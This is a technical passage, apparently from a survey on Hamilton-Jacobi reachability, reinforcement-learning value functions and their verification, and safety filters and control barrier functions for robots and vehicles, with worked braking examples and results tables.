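| Publisher-subscriber network, 80 variables: mean squared error | 0.023 | 0.026 | 5.886 |

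The quadrotor has to fly through an opening in a wall while keeping within strict speed limits. No controller can avoid failure from most random starting states, so even a perfect one would have a low success rate. The reinforcement learning method classed 68% of the states as safe and then failed in every run, which is more worrying. In the narrow passage, one car has to give way early to let the other through, and the 8 s horizon makes this hard to learn. The two equation-based methods are about equally accurate on the 80-variable network, so the gradient-free method's advantage is mainly on problems with long horizons and awkwardly shaped failure sets.

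It trained in one hour instead of four to six, though Feng and colleagues attribute most of the speedup to faster software. Because the method considers only extreme controls, it doesn't find the exact optimum for discrete time steps. For example, a vehicle that can only brake fully or accelerate fully for a whole step can't stand still. The method also requires dynamics that are linear in the control and the disturbance, although the program can otherwise treat the simulator as a black box.

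### Learning from transitions

Reinforcement learning doesn't need equations for the dynamics. A program observes that the system was in state x, applied the control u and arrived in x′. It computes the margin ℓ(x), looks up the network's current value estimate at x′, and moves the estimate at x towards a target computed from both. The transitions can come from a simulator, a real machine or old recordings. If there are too many controls to compare, a second network learns which one gives the highest value.

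The obvious target comes from the dynamic programming relation, without the time index:

V = min{ ℓ, max V′ },

where V′ is the value at the next state and the maximum is over the controls. (With a disturbance, max V′ becomes a maximum over u of the minimum over d.)

Like the long-horizon equation, this equation has more than one solution, and the updates can get stuck at a wrong one. If the network initially returns -5 everywhere, the target for a vehicle parked 50 m from the wall is also -5, so repeating the update never corrects the value. A grid solver guards against this by starting from ℓ, but a network that starts with random values lacks that safeguard.

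The remedy is a discount factor γ slightly below 1. Two versions are in use:

First update: V = min{ ℓ, γ max V′ }

Second update: V = (1 - γ)ℓ + γ min{ ℓ, max V′ }

For the parked vehicle with γ = 0.99, the first update moves the estimate from -5 to -4.95 and the second moves it to -4.45, so neither leaves it at -5.

Both updates are *contractions*: if two estimates of V differ by at most D at every state, they differ by at most γD after an update. Taking the maximum over the controls, or the minimum with the same ℓ, cannot increase the difference, and multiplying by γ reduces it. In the second update, the term (1 - γ)ℓ is the same for both estimates, so it cancels. Repeated updates therefore make all estimates converge to a single solution. Without discounting, the difference is only guaranteed not to grow.

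The idea dates from 2018, when *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* used a contraction of this kind to link reachability to reinforcement learning. The second update comes from *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 paper by Fisac, Lugovoy and others. According to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, that paper reported results for systems with up to 18 state variables.

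### A chain that ends in failure

A simple chain of states shows how each update changes V differently. The margin is 1 in every state until the system reaches a failure that no control can prevent, where the margin is -1. The true value of a state k steps before the failure is -1.

The second update gives -1 in the failure state itself. One step earlier it gives (1 - γ) × 1 + γ × (-1), or 1 - 2γ, and k steps earlier

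V = 1 - 2γᵏ.

This is positive once γᵏ falls below one half. With γ = 0.99, that happens at k = 69, so every state 69 or more steps before certain failure counts as safe.

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, describe γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step. The episode then reaches a failure k steps away with probability γᵏ and otherwise stops while the margin is still 1. The discounted value is the average of these two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so a distant failure has little effect on it.

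A γ closer to 1 reduces the error but slows down the learning:

| γ | Updates that guarantee a 100-fold reduction in error | Steps before failure at which states start to count as safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | 693 |

Since ℓ is never smaller than min{ℓ, max V′}, mixing in some of ℓ can only raise the result. The second update therefore never makes a safe state look unsafe, but it can produce false-safe states, which are the more dangerous error.

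The vehicle shows the same effect. With steps of 0.1 s and γ = 0.99, the boundary for an approach at 10 m/s moves from 10 m to about 9.3 m. At 30 m/s, stopping takes 6 s, or 60 steps, and the boundary moves from 90 m to about 74 m. A vehicle 75 m from the wall at 30 m/s then counts as safe, even though it hits the wall at 12 m/s under full braking. With γ = 0.999, the boundary is at about 88 m.

The effect of a given γ depends on the number of steps, so it changes with the update rate. Sixty-nine steps last 6.9 s at ten updates per second and 1.4 s at fifty.

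The scale of the margin also affects the error. If the margin is 10 before the failure instead of 1, states 10 or more steps before the failure count as safe. If the margin is 1 before the failure and -9 in it, only states 230 or more steps before the failure count as safe. Without discounting, such rescaling would not change the safe set. With the second update, a designer can reduce the error by capping large positive margins or making the margin more negative in failure states.

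### Keeping the sign but losing the margin

The first update gives

V = -γᵏ

in the same chain, which is negative for every k. In general, its solution is the lowest *discounted* margin on the best trajectory, where the margin t steps ahead counts γᵗ times. Multiplying by a positive number doesn't change a sign, so a failure remains negative however far away it is. For the vehicle 75 m from the wall at 30 m/s, the first update gives about -8, correctly marking it as unsafe.

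But discounting gives every state that is safe forever the value 0. If a system stays safe forever, its margins are multiplied by smaller and smaller factors, so the lowest discounted margin approaches 0. A vehicle parked 50 m from the wall therefore gets the same value as one parked 10 cm from it.

The set of states with V ≥ 0 is still correct, but the set with V ≥ ε is then empty for any positive ε, so a filter with a margin threshold would always override the policy. Small errors in the network also matter more. In the chain with γ = 0.99, the value 300 steps before failure is about -0.05, so an error of that size is enough to make the state look safe.

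One value function can serve for every threshold only if subtracting ε from ℓ lowers V by ε everywhere. To check this for the second update, subtract ε from both ℓ and V′:

(1 - γ)(ℓ - ε) + γ min{ ℓ - ε, max V′ - ε } = (1 - γ)ℓ + γ min{ ℓ, max V′ } - ε.

The right-hand side is V - ε, so the shift works. For the first update, the same substitution gives

min{ ℓ - ε, γ max V′ - γε }.

One term falls by ε and the other only by γε, so V - ε does not solve the shifted problem. For example, a vehicle parked 5 m from the wall stays safe forever if the wall moves 2 m closer, so its new value is 0, while V - ε would be -2. An engineer who uses the first update must therefore choose ε before training and build it into ℓ.

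With the second update, a positive threshold also offsets some of the error from discounting. In the chain with γ = 0.99, a threshold of 0.5 excludes states up to 137 steps before failure instead of 68. But it also excludes states whose margin would stay at 0.4 forever.

### Raising the discount factor during training

The usual remedy for the second update is to start with a low γ, so that the estimates settle quickly, and raise it towards 1 during training. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this as the standard procedure, and they raise γ from 0.9 to 0.99 in the baseline for their experiments.

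The mathematical justification for discounting is that the discounted value approaches the true one as γ tends to 1. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* relies on this limit, and Rao and colleagues identify the states with nonnegative value as the safe set only in the limit. A program that stops at γ = 0.99 learns the value function for that γ, which may not show an inevitable failure 69 steps away. Setting γ to 1 would remove this error, but it would also remove the contraction property.

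Randomness also creates false-safe states. When the next state is random, Rao and colleagues average V′ over the possible outcomes. If V′ is 1 with probability 0.9 and -1 with probability 0.1, the average is 0.8, even though the system is lost one time in ten.

### An operator that preserves the sets

*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, from July 2026, develops the first update for continuous time. It starts from a discounted value function that Choi and others had proposed in 2021, and derives an update that has this function as its only solution. For a time step σ and a discount rate λ, the factor is γ = e^(-λσ). In the version for avoiding failure, the update is

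V(x) = sup over u of min{ lowest discounted margin during the step, γ V(x′) }.

Because the update includes the margins during the step as well as at its start, it detects a fast vehicle passing through a thin obstacle between two updates. The step length still involves a trade-off. With λ = 1 per second, a step of 0.1 s gives γ ≈ 0.905, and 46 updates reduce any initial error about a hundredfold. A step of 0.01 s needs ten times as many updates for the same reduction.

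The researchers tested the method on two small systems, using a network of sine functions and a known model of the dynamics. The first was a point mass that has to reach a target and has the same equations of motion as the vehicle in front of the wall. Its learned values closely matched those from a conventional solver. For the second, a Dubins car that has to avoid a round obstacle, the learned values differed from the undiscounted ones, as expected, but the boundaries of the unsafe sets matched well.

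The second result needs some care because, with an infinite horizon, the exact value is 0 throughout the safe set, so the position of a plotted zero line depends on small errors in the network. A finite horizon, which the theory also covers, avoids this. If the margin is 1 throughout 100 steps and γ = 0.99, the value is 0.37 instead of 0, which leaves some room for a threshold. However, the fixed horizon can again miss later failures.

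The convergence proof covers the exact update and its discrete-time version, but not the neural network. After each update, the program fits the network to the new targets, and this fitting can increase the difference between two estimates even though the update reduces it. As the paper notes, whether the whole procedure converges is an open question.

### Looking further ahead in each update

Both discounted updates use only one step of lookahead, so information about a failure travels back through the states one step per update. An error in the estimate at the next state also makes the target wrong. In a June 2026 paper, Chen and colleagues use longer stretches of recorded trajectories.

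For each state, the program draws a random number of steps, n, which averages 1/(1 - λ), or 100 steps for λ = 0.99. (This λ is a probability, not the discount rate of the previous method.) It then finds the lowest margin over those n steps. With probability δⁿ, where δ is also slightly below 1, it takes the lower of that margin and the network's estimate for the state reached after those steps. Otherwise it uses that margin alone.

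The update is a contraction whenever δ is below 1, and its solution approaches the undiscounted value as λ approaches 1, so convergence and accuracy no longer depend on the same parameter. With λ = δ = 0.99, each update roughly halves the largest error, while a one-step update with γ = 0.99 is only guaranteed to reduce it by 1%.

The method still has a bias at any λ below 1. If there is no limit on n, the value in the chain is

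V = 1 - 2 × 0.99ᵏ × (1 + 0.01k)

for λ = δ = 0.99. It becomes positive at 167 steps before failure instead of 69, so the blind spot is further away but hasn't disappeared. With λ = 0, n is always 1, and the average target is exactly the second update with γ = δ.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. They first trained a walking policy and then learned a value function for that policy, so the resulting sets show where this policy stays safe, not where the best controller could. In simulation, the robot walked on flat ground, on rough ground, or while balls flew at it. The researchers also pushed the real robot or threw balls at it.

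The table compares the method with the second update. The false-safe rate is the share of states before a failure that the network classified as safe. The warning time is given as a share of the time from the start of the run to the failure, which is the longest possible warning.

| Test | False-safe rate, λ-reachability | False-safe rate, second update | Warning time, λ-reachability | Warning time, second update |
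|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 0.2% | 49% | 100% | 22% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 6.5% | 60% | 98% | 22% |
| Simulation, balls | 6.1% | 60% | 99% | 23% |
| Real robot, pushes | 20% | 45% | 81% | 62% |
| Real robot, balls | 31% | 72% | 74% | 14% |

The differences are large, but each network in the simulations had only 2,000 training steps, which favours a method that learns quickly. The estimates for later states came from a slowly changing copy of the network, which moved 5% of the way towards the current network every ten steps. A one-step method therefore had little chance to pass information about a fall to the early states of a long run, and might have done better with more training. In the tests on the real robot, training lasted 10,000 steps, but the λ-reachability networks also had loss terms that the baseline lacked, so the longer look-ahead may not explain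 the whole difference.

On the real robot, a shorter look-ahead sometimes worked better. In the tests with pushes, λ = 0.5, which looks ahead only two steps on average, gave a false-safe rate of 19% and a warning time of 84%, both slightly better than with λ = 0.99. Chen and colleagues suggest that the robot's distant future is hard to predict because its joint readings are noisy, whereas a motion-capture system tracked the balls, which fly along smooth paths. They recommend matching the average look-ahead to the usual time between a disturbance and the failure it causes.

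## Checking a learned safe set

Even the better of the two methods in the humanoid tests produced many false-safe states. The opposite error is a *false-unsafe* state, which the estimate labels unsafe although a controller could avoid failure from it. This error only restricts the policy's choices, whereas a false-safe state can lead to a crash.

The direction of an error therefore matters more than its size. Suppose the true boundary for an approach at 10 m/s is 10 m from the wall, and one network puts it at 13 m while another puts it at 9.5 m. The first error is six times as large, but it only makes the vehicle brake 3 m early. With the second network, a vehicle that starts braking at the predicted boundary hits the wall at 2.2 m/s. Training that minimises the average squared error would select the second network.

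A network that labels every state unsafe has no false-safe states, so a check must also measure *recovery*, the share of the true safe set that the network labels safe.

### When a small error is not enough

Suppose the estimate V̂ differs from V by at most ε everywhere. If V̂ is at least ε at some state, then

V ≥ V̂ - ε ≥ 0,

so the state is in the true safe set. The states with V̂ ≥ ε also include every state with V ≥ 2ε, so this precaution costs little if ε is small. But the argument needs a bound on the largest error, and a low average error doesn't provide one.

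It also shows only that *some* controller can avoid failure. The learned controller may not be that one, because it chooses its control from the slope of V̂, and a small error in the value can hide a large error in the slope. Suppose that for an approaching vehicle

V̂ = p - v²/10 + 0.1 sin(30v).

V̂ is never wrong by more than 10 cm. At 10 m/s, the true slope in v is 2, but the ripple adds between -3 and 3, so the slope of V̂ changes sign twice in every 0.21 m/s. The learned controller brakes where the slope is positive and accelerates towards the wall where it is negative. The speed soon reaches a peak of the ripple and stays constant there as the controller alternates between braking and accelerating. A vehicle 15 m from the wall has V = 5 and V̂ of at least 4.9, yet this controller drives it into the wall at about 10 m/s.

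Jang and Xiao (2026) report a similar result in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*. They trained DeepReach for a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables in a room full of spheres. Of the states that the network classified as safe, 99.3% had at least one of 1,027 trial control sequences that avoided every obstacle for the one-second horizon, but the network's own controller collided from 13%. This was a hard case because the room was 8.6 times as large as the ones for which they had set the training budget, but it shows that a check has to include the controller as well as the values.

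### Proving that the set is safe

A proof doesn't have to compare V̂ with V at all. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, verify two conditions for a fixed backup policy that leads from each state x to a next state x′. With the signs converted, they are:

V̂(x) ≥ 0 implies ℓ(x) ≥ 0;
V̂(x) ≥ 0 implies V̂(x′) ≥ 0.

Together, the two conditions make the claimed set invariant under the backup policy and free of failure states. V̂ can still be far from V even if it meets both conditions. For the gentle driver who brakes at 2 m/s², the function p - v²/4 meets them, but at 10 m/s it is 15 m below the true value.

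The verifier searches for a state that violates either condition. Each unit in a ReLU network either passes on its input or outputs zero, and the network is linear once we fix which units do which. The search is therefore a *mixed-integer linear program*, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Each unit that could do either gets one such variable. The solver either returns a violating state, called a *counterexample*, or proves that there is none in the chosen region. Two layers of 32 units, the size of Clement and colleagues' value network, allow up to 2⁶⁴ combinations. The solver can exclude most of them without trying them, but the amount of computation can still grow exponentially with the size of the network.

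Training programs therefore first search for counterexamples with methods that need less computation, correct the network, and run the verifier only when they find no more. The usual search follows the network's gradient from one state to a nearby violation, so it can miss violations elsewhere. Clement and colleagues instead label random states as violating or not and fit a collection of decision trees to the labels, which gives boxes that cover most of the violating region. The program then draws many counterexamples from these boxes.

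The table compares the two searches' results, averaged over three runs. Of the states from which the backup policy avoids failure for 100 steps, the certified share is the fraction in the proved set.

| System | State variables | Certified share, gradient search | Certified share, boxes | Total time, gradient search | Total time, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 4 min | 2 min |
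| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 97 min | 21 min |
| Model racing car | 4 | none in 150 min | 61.6% | none in 150 min | 29 min |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 139 min | 33 min |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 133 min | 29 min |

The boxes save a lot of time, but they substantially enlarge the certified set only for the robot arm and the racing car. They don't help with the pole on a cart, where the violating region has curved edges that boxes fit badly. None of these systems has more than six state variables, which is also about the limit for grids. So far, formal proofs have not extended reachability to larger systems, although a verified network is much smaller than a grid and quicker to evaluate.

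The proof also relies on a second neural network that imitates the dynamics under the backup policy. The guarantee holds for the actual system only if that imitation is exact throughout the certified set. Clement and colleagues suggest adding a margin to the second condition to account for the network's error.

In *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) verify a network that assigns a score Q(x, u) to a state x and a control u together. A filter can use this score to judge a proposed control without predicting the next state. The second condition becomes that if Q(x, u) ≥ 0, some control u′ at the next state also has a nonnegative score. To prove that such a u′ exists, they train another network to suggest one and verify that the suggestion always works. The proof requires a model of the dynamics, though running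 the filter does not.

Correcting counterexamples can eventually empty the safe set, because each correction lowers the score at one state and usually at nearby states too. An empty set satisfies both conditions, since they apply only to states the network classifies as safe. In all four of Li and colleagues' tasks, an ordinary network could be verified only once its safe set was empty.

Their remedy is a network that multiplies the outputs of two branches, one that receives the state and one that receives both the state and the control. This suits the problem because the effect of a control on V is roughly the control times a factor that depends on the state. For the approaching vehicle, that factor is -v/5. With the new network, which has 2,560 parameters instead of 6,144, a verified set remained in every task. In the double integrator task, which has the same equations of motion as the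 vehicle, the verified set was visibly smaller than the true one. The tasks had only three to six inputs, counting both states and controls.

### Training that errs on the safe side

For larger systems, training can at least push the errors in the harmless direction. Jang and Xiao train a function W(x, t) to have two properties:

W ≤ ℓ everywhere;
∂W/∂t + H(x, ∇W) ≥ 0 wherever W ≥ 0.

A function with both properties is a *subsolution* of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. By the second property, W never decreases while the controller uses the control derived from W. A trajectory that starts with W ≥ 0 therefore keeps W ≥ 0, and by the first property its margin stays nonnegative. So every state with W ≥ 0 is safe under the learned controller, which the bound on the size of the error did not guarantee.

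A subsolution, unlike V, can satisfy both inequalities strictly, so there are many. The gentle driver's function p - v²/4 is one, with H = 1.5|v| for an approaching vehicle. On the safe set, the true value function V is the upper limit of all subsolutions. Training therefore maximises W while penalising violations of the second property, and W approaches V from below. The network's output is the margin minus a nonnegative amount, so the first property holds by construction, apart from a slight smoothing of the margin.

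Training on the equation itself, as DeepReach does, tends to err in the other direction. As the earlier zigzags showed, a function can satisfy an equation everywhere except at its kinks and still be wrong. Jang and Xiao prove that in avoidance problems without a disturbance, any such function that starts from the correct end condition lies on or above V. When they trained their own network this way, it missed 0.7% of the safe set, compared with 0.9% for the subsolution version, but it produced false-safe states and collided in up to 0.14% of runs. The subsolution version had no false-safe states or collisions in the same test.

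They also wanted one network to handle any arrangement of obstacles without retraining. This is ordinarily difficult because V can depend on obstacles at any distance. For example, a robot parked in an open field has a value equal to its distance from the nearest obstacle, even if that obstacle is a kilometre away.

Capping the margin removes this dependence. Replace ℓ with the smaller of ℓ and a constant c > 0. As with the earlier rescalings of the margin, V changes in the same way:

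V_capped = min{ V, c }.

Since c is positive, the safe set stays the same. Suppose the robot's speed is at most s and the horizon is T. The robot can travel no further than sT, so an obstacle that starts more than sT + c away stays beyond the cap c and can't affect the value. For a vehicle with a top speed of 10 m/s, a horizon of 2 s and a cap of 2 m, the network only needs obstacles within 22 m as input. As in the earlier tanh example, a threshold above the cap would exclude every state.

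Since only this local window matters, the network can train on small scenes and work in large ones. The program can also search the possible windows for violations and train the network on the worst ones. On two million test windows, this reduced the share of violations from 0.22% to 0.08%. Each window can hold at most six discs. If a scene puts more than six in a window, the program replaces pairs of discs with larger ones that cover them, which can only make the obstacles bigger.

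In nine test settings with a Dubins car, the network recovered 96.7 to 99.9% of the true safe set, with no collisions and no false-safe states beyond the grid's tolerance. Each of the six competing methods had collisions or such false-safe states in at least one setting. In three more crowded settings, where the program had to merge discs, the network recovered only 86 to 94%. One scene there contained 784 false-safe grid points, all in windows with merged discs larger than any in training, which a simple check on disc size can detect. Two of 48,000 runs with eight discs also ended in collisions, but both started from states that were truly safe, so the error was in the controller.

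For the ten-variable quadrotor, the collision rate was between 0.004% and 0.16%, lower in every setting than with either competing method. Among dense obstacles, however, the network recovered only 79% of the reference safe set. Jang and Xiao do not claim a formal guarantee, because the network is trained to satisfy the second property but may not do so everywhere.

### What a clean test proves

If a proof is out of reach, a tester can draw random states from the claimed safe set, run the learned controller from each in simulation, and count the failures. Let r be the unknown share of claimed states from which it fails. The probability that N independent samples all succeed is (1 - r)ᴺ. For r = 1% and N = 688, this is

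0.99⁶⁸⁸ ≈ 0.00099.

If the failure rate were 1% or more, the probability of seeing no failures in 688 samples would be less than 0.1%. A test with no failures therefore supports a failure rate under 1% with 99.9% confidence. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of state variables, which makes the method attractive for large systems.

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, give the general rule for k failures in N samples. The rate is below r with confidence 1 - β if

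sum for i = 0 to k of C(N, i) rⁱ (1 - r)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N samples. A test that allows one failure needs 920 samples instead of 688 for the same guarantee. They derive the rule first from *scenario optimization*, which replaces a requirement on all cases with one on random samples, and then from *conformal prediction*, which uses the ranking of past errors to bound the next one. Both give the same bound.

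The guarantee holds only for the distribution the samples came from. Suppose the false-safe states make up 0.5% of the claimed set and all lie near its edge. Uniform sampling can correctly support the claim that less than 1% of the set is false-safe, but a policy that keeps steering the system towards the edge may keep it near there half the time. In Jang and Xiao's scenes with few spheres, the quadrotor collided in 0.01% of all runs but in about 0.3% of those that started within half a metre of a sphere. The guarantee also requires the simulations to match reality, and it does not cover failures after the simulated horizon.

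A tester can also use the failures to correct the set. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, look for the highest value that the network gives to any state from which its own controller fails. All states with higher values are safe under that controller for the simulated horizon. They estimate this level by sampling states with values above a current guess, raising the guess to the highest value among the failures, and repeating until a new batch has no failures. With 75,683 samples per batch, their theorem gives a failure rate of at most 0.1% among states above the final estimate, with a 10⁻¹⁶ probability that this bound is wrong.

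A single outlier can raise this level enough to exclude many safe states. The 2023 rule allows a slightly weaker guarantee in exchange for a larger certified set. In a problem with three cars and nine state variables, lowering the guaranteed safe share from 99.999% to 99.974% raised the certified volume from 0.56 to 0.81.

A high recovery rate means little until the false-safe states have been removed. Jang and Xiao applied the 2022 correction to all the methods in their comparison. In a scene type with 40 discs, one competing network recovered 99% of the safe set before the correction and only 21% after it. Their own network recovered 88% before and 90% after, though these two figures come from partly different scenes.

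Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, combine a cautious test of the whole state space with local tests during operation. They apply this to a simulated drone race with 12 state variables, in which the drone must overtake an opponent safely. If the drone is outside the certified region, the program draws a ball around the nearest point on that region's edge and simulates runs from random states inside the ball. If any run fails, the program shrinks the ball to exclude that run's starting state and tests again with new samples.

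Two details weaken the guarantee. First, repeated testing gives a bad set more chances to pass. With 20 attempts at 99.9% confidence each, the chance that a bad set passes can approach 2%. Smith and colleagues apply their theorem only to the last batch and leave the full procedure to future work. Second, their global bound limits the share of *all sampled states* that are both certified and unsafe. If the certified region contains 10% of the samples, a bound of 1% would still allow 10% of that region to be unsafe.

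### Adjusting to errors during operation

These tests need independent samples, but a moving robot's successive states depend on each other. *Adaptive conformal inference* avoids this requirement by adjusting its error allowance after each prediction. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses it to set the switching threshold of a learned filter.

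At each step, the network scores the chosen control. One step later, the program computes the score that the network should have given, using the second discounted update and the value at the new state. The difference shows how far the first score was too high. The program adds an allowance to the threshold, which is a quantile of these past differences. It picks the quantile that past differences exceeded with frequency α_t, and updates α_t by

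α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α - e_t),

where e_t is 1 if the latest difference exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise. With the values α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05 from their car experiment, each such error lowers α_t by 0.04, which makes the filter more cautious, and each step without one raises it by 0.01. The two balance at one error in five steps. If α_t starts at 0.2, the actual share of errors after 1,000 steps is guaranteed to be within 1.7 percentage points of 20%.

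This is a weak safety guarantee, and Huriot and colleagues call it "soft". It limits only an average, and a single error can cause a crash. It also compares the network's estimates only with its own later estimates, so if V̂ is too high by about the same amount at successive states, the differences stay small and the threshold hardly changes.

The adaptive threshold still did better than a fixed one in tests. In a simulated driving task with camera images, the learned value was below the safety limit in 140 of 1,000 steps with the fixed threshold and in 36 with the adaptive one at α = 0.2. The car reached about 1.2 goals per run with either threshold, compared with 5.9 without a filter. The step counts are based on the learned value, so they don't measure how many collisions the method prevented.

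### How much of the true set a checked set can cover

A checked set can come close to the largest safe set, at least for a small system. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) start from a small set around a steady motion, where a simple linear controller is provably safe. They then train a policy to steer the system into that set. A state counts as safe if a simulation of the policy from that state reaches the small set in time without failing. The learned policy needs no proof, because the simulation checks it for each state individually.

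They compared the learned set with a reachability computation for a unicycle that has to stay in its lane, using a grid of 256 by 241 points in lateral position and heading at a single speed of 5 m/s. The learned set contained 98.18% of the grid points that the computation classed as safe. For this comparison, they trained a separate policy and gave it 3 s to reach the small set, whereas the policy in their driving experiments had 1 s. The guarantee also requires known dynamics without a disturbance. Yun and colleagues used the same method on a quadrotor with ten state variables, but computing its largest safe set on a grid was impractical, so the coverage there is unknown.

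## Overriding a learned policy at run time

A filter that follows the switching rule executes either the policy's control or the safest one. This kept Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor from crashing, but the control can change abruptly when the filter switches, and the filter can switch many times a second, which engineers call *chattering*.

Suppose a policy always accelerates towards the wall, the threshold is 2 m, and the filter checks V every 0.1 s. When the filter has stopped the vehicle 2 m from the wall, V is still at the threshold, so the filter may command another 0.1 s of full acceleration, now away from the wall. V rises to 2.025 m, the policy regains control and accelerates towards the wall, and 0.2 s later the filter brakes again. The vehicle keeps rocking back and forth over 5 cm, and its acceleration changes direction every 0.2 s.

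Wabersich and colleagues point out that a filter with no delay could switch infinitely often in a finite time. The usual remedy is to keep the safest control for a minimum time after each takeover. A short minimum still allows chattering, but the policy is rarely in control if the minimum is long. Engineers also blend the policy's control gradually into the safest control as V approaches the threshold.

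The safest control also ignores the task, which is why the rule forced Borquez and colleagues' wheeled robot into the sharpest possible turns.

### The set of safe controls

Smaller corrections require knowing all the safe controls, not just the safest. If the controller holds each control for one step, the *set of safe controls* at a state x is

U_safe(x) = { u : V(x′) ≥ 0 for every disturbance within the bounds },

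where x′ is the state one step later. Wang, Dhande and Bansal (2024), in *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance with a Control-Constrained Formulation*, use a continuous-time version, in which the control only has to keep the system in the safe set for the next instant. *Action projection* means executing the safe control closest to the one the policy proposes.

For the vehicle, take steps of 0.1 s and no disturbance. At 12 m and 10 m/s, V is 2, and holding u for one step gives

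V(x′) = 1 + 0.205u - 0.001u².

This is nonnegative when u is at least about -4.77. The filter therefore leaves braking and coasting unchanged, and reduces full acceleration towards the wall only slightly, from -5 to -4.77 m/s². At 10 m, on the boundary of the safe set, the first term is -1 instead of 1. Only u = 5 is safe there, so the vehicle brakes fully whatever the policy outputs.

Projection doesn't make the braking smoother here. With a policy that always accelerates, the control jumps from -4.77 to 5 in a single step. This is typical of boundary states whose lowest margin still lies ahead. At these states, the highest rate of change of V that the controller can guarantee is zero. Any control that achieves a lower rate makes V fall, so projection allows only the safest controls, and the switching rule would also have chosen one of those.

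Projection helps when several controls are equally safe. If the vehicle moves over a yard and has a separate motor for each direction, it may have to brake fully to avoid one wall while its motion along that wall doesn't affect V. Projection keeps the policy's control along the wall, whereas switching replaces the controls in both directions. Projection also stops the rocking, because when the vehicle is standing at the threshold, the safe control closest to full acceleration towards the wall is u = 0.

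### Limiting how fast the value may fall

To make the braking itself gradual, the filter has to intervene before the boundary. A *control barrier function* is a function h that is negative on the failure set and satisfies a condition on its rate of change. In every state with h ≥ 0, some control must achieve

dh/dt ≥ -α(h),

where α is zero at zero and strictly increasing. The simplest choice is α(h) = κh, with a positive constant κ. The filter executes the control closest to the policy's among those that satisfy the inequality. The further the system is from the boundary, the faster h may fall, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. If the dynamics are linear in the control, finding this control is a *quadratic program*, a type of optimization problem that a computer can solve quickly enough for real-time use.

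With V as the barrier function, the condition for a vehicle approaching at speed s is

u ≥ 5 - 5κV/s.

At 10 m/s, this gives the following limits on u, in m/s²:

| Distance | V | Lowest permitted u, κ = 1 per second | Lowest permitted u, κ = 5 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 | -5 | -5 |
| 20 m | 10 | 0 | -5 |
| 15 m | 5 | 2.5 | -5 |
| 12 m | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 m | 0 | 5 | 5 |

If the policy commands a constant speed, the filter starts braking gently at 20 m for κ = 1 and at 12 m for κ = 5. Even if V falls as fast as the condition allows, it shrinks exponentially and never reaches zero.

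The drawback is that the filter now overrides some safe controls. At 15 m the vehicle could hold its speed for another half second and still stop, but with κ = 1 it has to brake at 2.5 m/s² immediately. A larger κ restricts the policy less but makes the braking more abrupt.

### Finding and repairing a barrier function

Barrier functions are hard to find, especially when brakes or motors are weak. Experts often design them by hand, and the results may be unsafe in some states and too cautious in others. Computing the reachability value function V is a systematic alternative. Wherever V has a gradient, some control keeps V from falling, so V satisfies the barrier condition there for every κ. Its safe set is also the largest possible.

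The difficulty arises at the kinks, such as where a car heads straight for a post and can pass it equally well on either side. A program that estimates the slope from grid points on both sides may get zero. The steering then drops out of the barrier condition where the car most needs to steer. The condition can require steering left slightly to one side of the kink and right slightly to the other, so a small measurement error can reverse the command. Wabersich and colleagues list the smoothness of barrier functions from reachability, and its consequences for safety, as an open research question.

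A solver can also start from an expert's function and improve it. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Tonkens and Herbert, 2022) runs the usual grid computation but starts it from the expert's function h instead of the margin ℓ. The table gives the smallest distance that each computation classes as safe at 10 m/s when h is the gentle driver's function, p - v²/4 for an approaching vehicle.

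| Horizon | Starting from the margin | Starting from the gentle driver's function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 25 m |
| 1 s | 7.5 m | 13.75 m |
| 2 s | 10 m | 10 m |

Both computations can reach the true boundary, but only the second can be stopped early with a guarantee of safety, and only if it starts from a safe function. Tonkens and Herbert prove that every intermediate result is then safe too. They also prove that if the starting function is unsafe, the computation never adds an unsafe state that the function excluded, and the final set is safe. The final set may be smaller than the largest safe set, although in their simulations the two were the same or nearly so.

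One of those simulations modeled a cruise control whose barrier function, like the vehicle's, subtracted a braking distance. The expert's version ignored friction and air resistance, which help a car slow down. The refined version included them, so the car could hold its desired speed for longer before the filter intervened. The method suits only small systems because it uses a grid.

### A barrier learned against an opponent

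For larger systems, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, learn a score Q(x, u, d), the lower of the present margin and the value at the next state after control u and disturbance d. Their filter picks the control closest to the policy's that satisfies

min over d of Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(V(x)),

where β is strictly increasing, zero at zero and never larger than its argument. With β(V) = 0.9V, for example, V may lose at most a tenth of its value per step. For the vehicle at 12 m and 10 m/s with steps of 0.1 s, this requires u to be at least 3.98, almost the same as κ = 1 in the earlier table.

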